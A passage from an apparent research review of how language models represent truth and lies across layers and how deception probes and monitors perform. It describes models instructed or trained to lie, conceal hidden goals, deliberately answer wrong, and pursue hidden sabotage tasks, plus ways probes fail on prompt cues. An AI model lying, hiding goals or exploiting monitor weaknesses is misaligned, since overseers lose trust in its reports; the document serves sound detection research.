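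Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights to check that the probes weren't constructing the direction themselves. At layer 12, four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on the randomized model, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found a different accuracy curve in the closely related Llama-3-8B. On statements about which language a person speaks, a linear probe was over 95% accurate at all middle and late layers, and its accuracy peaked at layer 11 (34% depth).

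| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b | Accuracy on a new topic | Best at 63% depth, of five layers tested |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | Effect of patching the end of the statement | Present up to 38% |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Variance ratio | Peak at 38% |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Probe accuracy | Peak at 34%, then over 95% to the end |

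The choice of measure explains much of the difference between the last two rows. Suppose the average true and false vectors are equally far apart at layers 12 and 25, but the vectors at layer 25 also vary because the model is preparing many different next words. The spread within each group is then larger at layer 25, so the variance ratio is lower. A linear probe can ignore variation in unrelated directions, so its accuracy may not fall. The variance ratio therefore peaks where truth stands out most from other variation, even if a probe can still detect it at other layers.

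Where truth appears also depends on the token position and the kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark used the vectors at the full stop because those at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. In their visualisations, true and false statements separated at a later layer when each statement joined two claims with "and", probably because the model has to evaluate both claims first.

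Bao and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the type of probe. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they tested each model at only one layer, at 33–41% depth. The directions for plain and negated statements aligned only in later layers of Llama-2-13B, so the probes might have succeeded at a deeper layer in the weaker models.

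### Why predicting text could make a model mark truth

Language models aren't trained to label statements as true or false, so something about predicting text must reward them for distinguishing the two. Azaria and Mitchell pointed out that the text following a statement often depends on whether the statement is true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to mention that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it may go on to discuss other planets.

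Ravfogel and colleagues turn a related idea into a model that they can analyse. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. Their artificial texts have the form x y x′ y′, for example "France Paris Japan Tokyo", where each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that notices whether the first pair is correct can better predict the second attribute. If there are very many possible attributes, it reduces its average prediction error by

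H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Small transformers still learned to mark truth at ρ = 0.99, and even at 0.999.

In a one-layer version, the model detects a false pair because its parts fail to cancel. If in(·) stands for a word's input vector and out(·) for the vector that predicts it, and all strengths are set to 1, the attention operation adds the following:

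France adds −in(France) + out(Paris)

Paris adds in(France) − out(Paris)

Rome adds in(Italy) − out(Rome)

The sum is zero for "France Paris". For "France Rome", four terms remain, with a total squared length of 4, so a false pair makes the vector longer.

Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length, lets the model use this difference. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the four leftover terms. After a true pair, normalisation leaves the rest at length 1. After a false pair, the whole vector has length √5, so the rest shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The rest includes the prediction for the next attribute, which is therefore more confident after a true statement.

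Normalisation also makes truth linearly readable. Before normalisation, false pairs differ from true ones in many directions, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no plane can separate the two groups in this model. Normalisation makes the shared part of the vector longer for true pairs than for false ones, so a plane can then separate them.

In experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, small transformers memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500, and it appeared abruptly. This order makes sense because a model must be able to recall the expected attribute to detect a mismatch. The same requirement would explain why truth is hard to read in the earliest layers of a large model, although the researchers doubt that large models use exactly this mechanism.

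As predicted, Llama-3-8B made the correct last word of a new sentence about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the true-minus-false direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. In a truthful report that a merger fell through, the merger would be marked "certainly false", so the figures may show only that denials cluster.

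If a truth signal comes from comparing a statement with what the model recalls, it will mark any mistake the model has learned as true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If so, a truth probe would provide evidence of what the model represents as true, which is what researchers need to study lying, but only indirect evidence of the facts.

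### How context moves the truth direction

What a model represents as true can change within a conversation. Yang and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) in which a model first represented statements as non-factual but came to represent them as factual as the context grew.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the effect of adding a passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, to a prompt. They told a model to support or to refute a statement and recorded its state just before the first word of the reply. For each statement, the truth vector v is the state before a true reply minus the state before a false one. The angle between the vectors with and without the passage is

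θ = arccos [v_with · v_without / (‖v_with‖ ‖v_without‖)]

In all four models, θ was close to 90° in early layers and fell sharply towards the middle. It was lowest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (47% depth) and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. In later layers it stayed level or rose again. Probes for truth were also often most accurate in the middle layers.

The fall in θ may partly reflect the prompt's instruction rather than truth. For any one statement, the two replies also differ in whether the prompt asked the model to support or refute it, and this difference is the same with and without the passage. This shared difference should make the two vectors more alike once the model has processed the instruction, regardless of any change in how the model represents truth.

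Comparing passages avoids this problem. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced a larger θ than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the models, θ rose again in later layers for the contradictory passages. Both kinds of passage came with the same kind of instructions, so the difference in θ must have come from the passages' content.

Context can also change the vector's length. Adarsh and colleagues divided the vector's squared length with the passage by its squared length without it. This ratio usually peaked in the middle layers, at 15 to 20 in the Llama model, and mostly stayed above 1 in later layers. In the last layer of that model, context increased the separation on seven of eight datasets.

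*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces a truth probe's output back to the words that caused it. It splits each vector into one part per input token and carries the parts through the layers, keeping the attention patterns and MLP activations fixed. Adding misinformation to factual prompts cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 60.6% to 3.3%. Masking the 30% of tokens that contributed most to an "untruthful" output raised accuracy to 59.2%, while masking tokens whose own vectors looked untruthful raised it only to 16.0%. The probe's output at one position can therefore depend mainly on words elsewhere in the prompt. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction, because masking removes the misleading words altogether.

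A truth direction found in one format may also fail in another. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions carried over well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to other formats.

### Tracing an instructed lie

The simplest way to study lying is to tell a model to lie about something it otherwise gets right. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) did this with LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers. The study used only statements that a smaller model classified correctly with high confidence. With the best prompts for lying, accuracy was often below 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have used information about which statements were true to answer incorrectly.

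Campbell and colleagues trained truth probes on the outputs of attention heads while the model was answering honestly, then tested them while it was lying. Up to about layer 23 (29% depth), many probes still worked, with accuracies of up to 90%. Beyond that layer, many fell far below chance, some to 10%. Reversing the output of a yes/no probe that is wrong 90% of the time makes it right 90% of the time, so the information was still there, but with its sign reversed.

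Campbell and colleagues then copied attention head outputs from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 (24–29% depth) raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Within those layers, only 46 heads mattered, fewer than 1% of the model's heads, and patching just these raised accuracy on scientific facts to 83%. They had selected the heads using 50 statements on that topic. On the other five topics, the same patch gave accuracies of 40–72%.

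Yang and colleagues traced the same reversal through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 156 different instructions to lie. At each layer, they computed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, once for honest runs and once for lying runs. The two directions were almost parallel in early layers. They began to diverge around layer 9 of 32 (28% depth), then became perpendicular, and ended up nearly opposite. The pattern was noisier in OLMo-3-7B, which was less reliable at following the instructions to lie.

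To find the components responsible, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in honest runs with their average outputs from lying runs. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 13 to 15 (41–47% depth). Patching a handful of them together produced most of the change in the answer, and the rotation increased along with it. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. The directions start to turn about four layers before these heads, so other components must start the rotation.

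*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) studied the same model with open questions, such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Between the question and the reply, a chat model processes a few formatting tokens that mark the start of its turn. At these tokens, the logit lens already showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and late layers.

Huan and colleagues then disabled parts of the model and scored how well it still lied. Their results, averaged over 200 examples, suggest the following order:

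| Layers | Relative depth | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 3–47% | MLPs at the formatting tokens help to form the lie |
| About 10 | 31% | The formatting tokens take in the subject, such as "Australia" |
| 11–12 | 34–38% | They take in the instruction, such as "lie" |
| About 13 | 41% | The last token reads the result |

Disabling the MLPs often made the model tell the truth, so the intervention did not simply break it. The same interventions did not show this pattern on honest prompts. Lying also depended on few attention heads. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced false answers to its ordinary error rate on questions where it rarely made mistakes but almost always lied on request. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the important layers were later, at 13 to 23.

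The two studies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used different questions and interventions, but both place the main steps between about 31% and 47% depth. In the same model, a user's stated opinion reaches the last token at layer 12. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared sycophancy and lying directly by patching individual heads in three models. The heads' effects in the two cases correlated at 0.49 to 0.93.

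### Does the truth remain after the model turns to the lie?

Probes can still separate true from false statements after the directions have turned, but this does not by itself show that the model keeps track of the truth while it lies. In these experiments the model answers only "True" or "False", and when it lies, it says "True" exactly when the statement is false. A probe that detects the planned answer therefore also separates true from false statements, with the sign reversed. If late layers held only the planned answer, the two directions would end up opposite, as both studies found.

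Two other results from Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. When the model was instructed to lie but told the truth anyway, the rotation was weaker, although this comparison rests on only six instructions. They also found a similar rotation in a task without deception, where Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side of Bob the plant is on. The direction that separates left from right turned almost as far as the truth direction did in lying. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a general way to transform representations, but the rotation would also appear if the early layers represented the facts in the prompt and the later ones represented the answer.

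Yang and colleagues measured rotation as the largest drop in cosine similarity between any layer in the first half and any in the second, which can range from 0 to 2. Because this picks the most extreme pair of layers, even random labels can produce a large value, so they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times for comparison. The average of 1.45 for lying was clearly larger than shuffling would produce (p < 0.0001), but the 1.16 for sycophancy was not (p = 0.63). Questions that the model got wrong through ignorance were supposed to show no rotation, but their lower value of 0.88 was statistically significant (p = 0.0003). Yang and colleagues caution that cosine similarity means little for those questions, because true and false statements did not separate along a single line.

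Open-ended questions could determine whether a model still represents the truth after it has settled on a lie. Many lies are possible about Australia's capital, so the right answer cannot be inferred from "Sydney" alone. If a probe could still identify Canberra in the layers after the model had settled on "Sydney", those layers would represent the truth separately from the lie. The logit lens readings from Huan and colleagues show the lies forming, but they do not test for this.

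### Lies that no one asked for

The layers found so far carry out an instruction to lie, which leaves the model no decision to make. A model that lies without being told to may use them differently. Yang and colleagues computed a direction that separates runs with an instruction to lie from honest runs. Failed lies lay on the same side as successful ones, so this direction reflects the instruction and not what the model then does. A second direction, computed from successful and failed lies, comes closer to representing a decision. Failed lies followed the honest runs along this direction. The example trajectories they plotted began to separate at around layer 9, where the rotation also starts.

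Yang and colleagues also gave the model roles with a motive to deceive. In one, it played a Volkswagen salesman who had to make the company sound appealing. When a customer asked whether the rigged emissions test was an accident, the model said it was. The truth direction rotated in these runs too. But they patched only runs with explicit instructions to lie, so it isn't known whether the heads in layers 13 to 15 also produce the salesman's lie.

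Huan and colleagues found some causal evidence in a similar setting, where a model sells a product with known flaws over three rounds of conversation. They steered the seller towards honesty at layers 10 to 15 (31–47% depth), using the direction that separates lying from honest prompts. The seller became more honest and sold less. Steering can therefore influence uninstructed lies at the same depth as instructed ones. As with any steering result, the model may still form these lies at other layers.

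## Does choosing the right layer make a better lie detector?

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main steps of an instructed lie occur between about 31% and 47% depth, so someone who wants to catch the model lying might place a deception probe in that range. A deception probe reads a model's internal state and flags it when it resembles the states that accompany lies. But the layer is only one of five choices in building such a probe, and several experiments from 2026 show how much it matters compared with the other four.

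### Building a deception probe

Much recent work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Their training data consist of plain facts, each paired with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers insert the fact as if the model had written it, so both versions of the reply contain the same words. They also discard the last five tokens of each fact. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give the example of a reply cut off at "The blue whale is the". The probe never receives the state at "largest" or "smallest", so it has to detect the effect of the instruction rather than check the fact.

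The researchers then choose a layer ℓ, a set R of token positions in the reply, and a way of pooling the results, which here is the average:

score = (1/|R|) Σ (w · h(ℓ, i) + b), summed over all positions i in R

The remaining choice is the threshold above which the probe flags a reply. Researchers often set it so that the probe flags only 1% of replies to harmless everyday requests.

Researchers often choose a layer by running a layer sweep and keeping the layer that does best on held-out training data. This method fails for Goldowsky-Dill's probe. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe for Llama 3.3 70B in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the sweep selected layer 4 of 80 (5% depth). The training data is probably easy to classify at that depth because attention can carry the word "honest" or "dishonest" forward from the instruction. They therefore chose the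 layer much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had, by testing probes on separate role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. This gave layer 22 (28% depth). On false answers from a different set of role-played characters, the probe's AUROC was 0.862 at layer 22 and 0.645 at layer 4.

A poor choice of layer can thus ruin a probe, and so can a poor threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

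### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues measured the effect of four of these choices by training 2,000 probes. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the token positions and the layer, then calculated how much of the variation in the probes' scores each factor explained. For any one factor, the share is

share = Σ n_k (m_k − m)² / Σ (a_j − m)²

Here a_j is the AUROC of probe j, m is the average AUROC over all probes, and m_k is the average over the n_k probes that use option k of the factor. If every layer had the same average AUROC, the share for layers would be zero.

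| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token positions | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These figures understate how much a layer can matter. On Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42 (48–74% depth), so they tested no layer as unsuitable as layer 4. The instructions varied much more widely, with 57 new pairs that included seven controls about behaviour that isn't deceptive. If the 2,000 probes included these controls, the controls would increase the share of variation explained by instructions. The share for layers also measures only an average effect. If one pair of instructions worked best at layer 20 and another at layer 31, the two effects could cancel out in the average and be counted in the 23.6% of variation that no factor explained.

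A second result from Gemma is better evidence against searching for the right layer. Natarajan and colleagues kept layer 20 for the rest of the study and tested probes on ten datasets of lies. With Goldowsky-Dill's instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. But when they trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So layer 20 contained the information needed to separate lies from honest replies in nearly every dataset, but the general-purpose probes used the wrong direction. A probe trained on one dataset can also exploit quirks of that dataset, so 0.993 probably overstates how well layer 20 represents lying itself.

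Better instructions helped most on questions from MASK, in which the model can answer correctly but the prompt pressures it to lie. Goldowsky-Dill's instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697 at the same layer.

### Probes that follow the prompt instead of the truth

von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on models playing characters who reject basic facts. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For each question, such as whether the Moon landing was staged, the model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. The dataset has 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models.

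Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones reasonably well. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true answer with the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When both answers followed the same character prompt, several probes scored below 0.5, ranking false answers as more truthful than true ones.

Three further tests looked for what the probes were detecting. Each made the false answer look better than the true one in some respect other than truth:

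- The prompt shows a game that rewards wrong answers, so that another wrong answer becomes more probable.
- The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, though the prompt leaves the model free to disagree with Nora.
- The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the format, while the false answer, "[11]", obeys it.

The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on the character tests and the bracket test. The last row shows a new probe that the researchers built after studying these failures.

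| What the probe learned from | Layer (depth) | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, read at the last word | 18 (23%) | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat, read at the end of the turn | 20 (25%) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 22 (28%) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 21 (26%) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
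| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, without labels | 34 (43%) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 31 (39%) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 34 (43%) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 32 (40%) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 36 (45%) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
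| New probe: statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 20 (25%) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Depth does not predict which probes work. Under the same character prompt, the best earlier probe is at 43% depth, and two of the worst are at 39% and 40%. The bracket test suggests that many probes detect obedience to an instruction. Only the probe from "Are you being deceptive?" passes the test, but it ranks most answers the wrong way round with the original prompts.

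The second and last rows of the table are the cleanest comparison because both probes use layer 20, the same kind of classifier and the same end-of-turn token. The new probe's training data adds questions that come with an order, such as to always answer "No", and each answer is labeled by whether it is factually correct, so obedience can't predict the label. This change raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976 under the same character prompt and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the bracket test. The new data also included a third topic, chemical symbols, but a version without it did equally well. The perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising for a probe designed to ignore obedience. The result on the characters is more informative because they were not in the training data.

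Token position also had a large effect. Moving the first probe in the table from the last word of the answer to the end-of-turn token, without changing the training data, raised its AUROC with the original prompts from 0.628 to 0.900. So Natarajan and colleagues' finding that token position explains less than 1% of the variation doesn't hold for every kind of probe.

The new probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models in both character tests. It could still rely on other false cues. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests for false cues but only 0.171 under the same character prompt, so something those tests don't cover must have caused the low score.

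Whether all these failures involve lies depends on how a lie is defined. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But a model playing a flat-earther might temporarily represent the Earth as flat, and then its answer would not be a knowing falsehood. This objection doesn't apply to the bracket test, which involves no character with different beliefs, and all but one of the earlier probes fail that test.

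### Lies instilled by training

The character tests show that a prompt asking for a lie leaves traces in the model's internal state, but lies learned in training may leave different ones. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied these lies with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some unwanted behaviour. They trained 13 from two Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours. One organism assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms such as "allée" when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The hidden belief appears in the model's written reasoning before the denial, which is evidence that the denial is a lie.

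They tested Goldowsky-Dill's kind of probe and a new follow-up probe. The follow-up probe reads the model's internal state at the "yes" or "no" after the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. Both probes use one layer, chosen by a search over layers using lies that the model was prompted to tell.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
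|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's kind | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's kind of probe still ranked many trained lies above honest replies, but its threshold no longer separated the two.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models a prompt that described the secret about the user's gender. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted models, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The other probe still did no better than guessing, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether or not the model had been trained to tell it.

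None of this shows whether a different layer would have worked better. If trained lies are easiest to detect at another layer, a search on prompted lies would miss that layer. Cooney and colleagues suggested using several layers, partly because their best single-layer detector for GLM 5.1, a large model, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 after extensive tuning.

### Adding layers one at a time

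In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each extra layer contributes, to find out how much of a company's model an outside auditor needs to see. Their probes first received the text of the question and reply, then a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to the reply, and then internal states averaged over the reply's tokens. The researchers added these states one depth at a time, starting at 97% depth and moving towards the input. At each new depth, they kept the trained parts of the probe fixed and trained only a new part and the final step that combines the parts.

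The lies came from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, each instructed to deceive a user who had asked whether a statement was true. Adding the first internal layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each later layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With 3,000 training examples, a probe using the layer at 97% depth already scored 0.98, which left little room for improvement. Mistral 24B was an exception and kept improving with further layers.

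This experiment can't show which single layer is best, because every probe started with the layer closest to the output. That layer's residual stream can still contain what earlier layers added. A probe that started at 40% depth might have gained just as much from its first layer. The result shows only that, for instructed lies in three of the four models, adding other depths helps little once a probe has the layer closest to the output.

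Probes with extra layers still detected new kinds of lie poorly. With all the layers and the most training data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed lies but 0.67 on other types. When a model lied by choosing a wrong answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47. Probes did best on this type of lie with only the text and the word probabilities, and slightly worse when they also had internal states. More training examples also tended to make transfer worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the richer input lets a probe fit details of the instructed lies, possibly including the instruction itself.

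### Six layers and a much larger dataset

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used a much broader set of training examples and several layers. Their FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a knowing falsehood. In nearly all of those, something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact shows that the statement is false, so the researchers can label the transcript without examining the model that will read it.

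Most transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the first reply and the answer to the follow-up can be true or false. "Yes" is honest after an accurate reply but false after an inaccurate one. The label depends on the final answer, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a lie in the first reply or recognising the word "Yes". The other transcripts include deception games, pressure to lie and misreported results from software tools. Other models wrote almost all of the text, so the probes were mostly trained on a model's state while it read a lie rather than while it produced one.

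All the probes read the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% depth. They differ in how they combine the layers and how many tokens they read. The sizes in the table are for Qwen3.5-397B.

| Design | How it combines the six layers | Tokens read | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages the results of six linear probes | One, at the end of the answer | 25 thousand |
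| MLPEnsemble | Averages the results of six small neural networks | One, at the end of the answer | 6.3 million |
| EFC | Joins the layers' vectors into one at each token | All in the last user and assistant turns | 3.2 million |
| Axial | Uses attention, first across tokens and then across layers | All in the last user and assistant turns | 7.3 million |

EFC stands for early-fusion covariance. It compresses each joined vector to a short vector g(i) of 64 numbers and measures how these numbers vary together over the n tokens:

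C = (1/n) Σ (g(i) − ḡ)(g(i) − ḡ)ᵀ

Here ḡ is the average of the short vectors. The score depends on features of C and on a separately learned average of the compressed states, so the order of the tokens doesn't matter. The axial probe is a small transformer with four blocks. In each block, a token's representation at a given layer draws first on earlier tokens at that layer, then on the same token at other layers. The probe could therefore learn to look for one sign of a lie at 42% depth and another at 80%.

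In most tests, the researchers also append a question and try both answers. For "Did you respond truthfully?", the score is

contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No"

Here "Yes" is the answer that would be false after a lie. Subtracting removes anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

The main tests used SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where an agent does a job for a user while a hidden instruction tells it to carry out another task. A detector had to flag the steps from the point where the agent started the hidden task. Earlier steps counted as negatives even though the hidden instruction is present throughout an episode, so detecting the instruction would not be enough. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads only the agent's actions as text. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

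Combining layers more flexibly helped on one agent and hurt on another. On SHADE-Arena, the researchers set each threshold so that 1% of innocent steps exceeded it. For the agent Kimi K3, the linear ensemble caught 16.4% of the relevant steps, the axial probe 61.2% and EFC 64.5%. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear ensemble caught 45.6%, the axial probe 29.9% and EFC 29.1%.

Even where EFC and the axial probe win, it may not be because they use several layers, since they also read more tokens than the ensembles. A fair test of whether more layers help would compare two axial probes that read the same tokens, one using a single layer and the other using six.

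The results for individual layers suggest that every depth from 30% to 90% carried a usable signal. Hollinsworth and colleagues planned to drop any layer from the two ensembles if its probe hardly learned from the training data, which they defined as a prediction error above 0.60. A probe that always guessed would have an error of 0.69 on the same measure. No layer in the final ensembles exceeded 0.51.

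More training data also helped, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the number of transcripts from 39,000 to 153,000 raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena by 0.01 or less for most combinations of probe and agent. With the number fixed at 39,000, using all 28 kinds of transcript instead of 14 made almost no difference.

### Denials of a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used seven of the model organisms on which Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective, and trained one more. Each organism falsely denied having its own hidden goal and truthfully denied having the goals of other organisms. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the remaining text gave little indication of which denials were false.

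With the follow-up question, the axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English. Its median was 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the simple linear ensemble and 0.91 for the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had been truthful. When the threshold allowed at most 2% false alarms, the axial probe caught only 40% of the lies on the median organism.

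The new organism shows that the probe responds to more than the wording of a denial. The organism promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and conceals this, but behaves normally with customers on a free plan. One line in the prompt states which kind of customer is asking. For business customers, the probe separated false denials of this goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free-plan customers, where the researchers regard the same denial as honest, the AUROC fell to 0.745. A probe that responded only to lies should have scored about 0.5 there, so part of its score probably reflects the goal's topic or some remaining trace of the goal.

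The failure on maths may have a different cause. The organism had learned to reason that it "was trained" to do badly, but it may not represent doing badly as its current goal while answering a question about itself. When the conversation included an example of the organism giving a wrong answer, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

The appendix to *Telling FIBS* most directly compares single layers with a combination of layers. Its probes are applied to the denial without a follow-up question and with the written reasoning left in. The honest denials also differ from those used by Cooney and colleagues, whose scores are averages over organisms from two Qwen models. The table gives the AUROC, shown for single layers as the range over four linear probes at 55–90% depth.

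| Probe | Four behaviours from AuditBench, an earlier test set | Secret about the user's gender | Maths | Median of the seven organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up probe by Cooney and colleagues | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Single layers, FIBS training data | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Axial probe, FIBS training data | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

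The choice among these four layers changes the median by 0.12, much more than one would expect from the 2.7% in the study of 2,000 probes. A single-layer probe closes roughly half of the gap between the earlier follow-up probe and the axial probe at the best layer, and none of it at the worst. But Hollinsworth and colleagues used the test results to identify the best layer, and an auditor would not have those results.

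### Two explanations for the gain from combining layers

The axial probe's advantage over single layers might mean that depth hardly matters once a probe can use several layers. Or it might mean that different lies show up at different depths, so a probe needs all of those depths. Henry's finding that a concept can peak at two depths, with nearly unrelated directions, makes the second explanation plausible.

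The maths organism gives some evidence that choosing the right layer can work better than combining several. The best single layer scored 0.79, while the axial probe, which combines that layer with five others, scored 0.70. But the appendix gives only the lowest and highest scores, so we can't tell whether the best layer for maths is also the best for the other organisms, in which case the lies wouldn't differ in depth.

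The linear ensemble's results on the hidden goals favour the first explanation. It gives each layer the same weight and can't learn that one lie shows at 42% depth and another at 80%, yet its median was within 0.01 of the axial probe's when both had the follow-up question. Averaging can also help when every layer carries the same signal, because it reduces noise. If k probes are equally good and their errors have a correlation of r with one another, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

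(1 + (k − 1) r) / k

If six layers each give an AUROC of 0.80, with normally distributed scores and unrelated errors, averaging the scores gives an AUROC of 0.98. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it gives 0.86. Errors at different layers are probably quite strongly correlated because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so the noise reduction from averaging may explain only part of the gain. The axial probe also reads more tokens and is far larger than a linear probe, which could account for some of the rest.

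For instructed lies, the evidence fits the first explanation better. Probes on a single layer near the middle or end of the network scored highly within a dataset, and changing the training data while keeping the layer fixed could turn a failing probe into a good one. For lies instilled by training, the layer matters more, and averaging over several layers is a reasonable precaution when the best one is unknown. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to publish scores at every layer for each kind of lie and test whether the best layer for one kind also works for the others.

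## Can knowing the depth help to monitor unspoken plans and goals?

Researchers can train a lie detector on labelled lies because they can arrange for a model to lie. They rarely have labelled examples of a plan the model never mentions. To label an internal state as "planning to mislead the grader", they would already have to know that the model was planning this. Without labels, they have no probe scores to compare, so a layer sweep can't find the best layer. Knowing in advance where plans tend to appear could partly make up for this, or at least reduce the number of layers and tokens to inspect.

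### Deployed monitors hardly search for a layer

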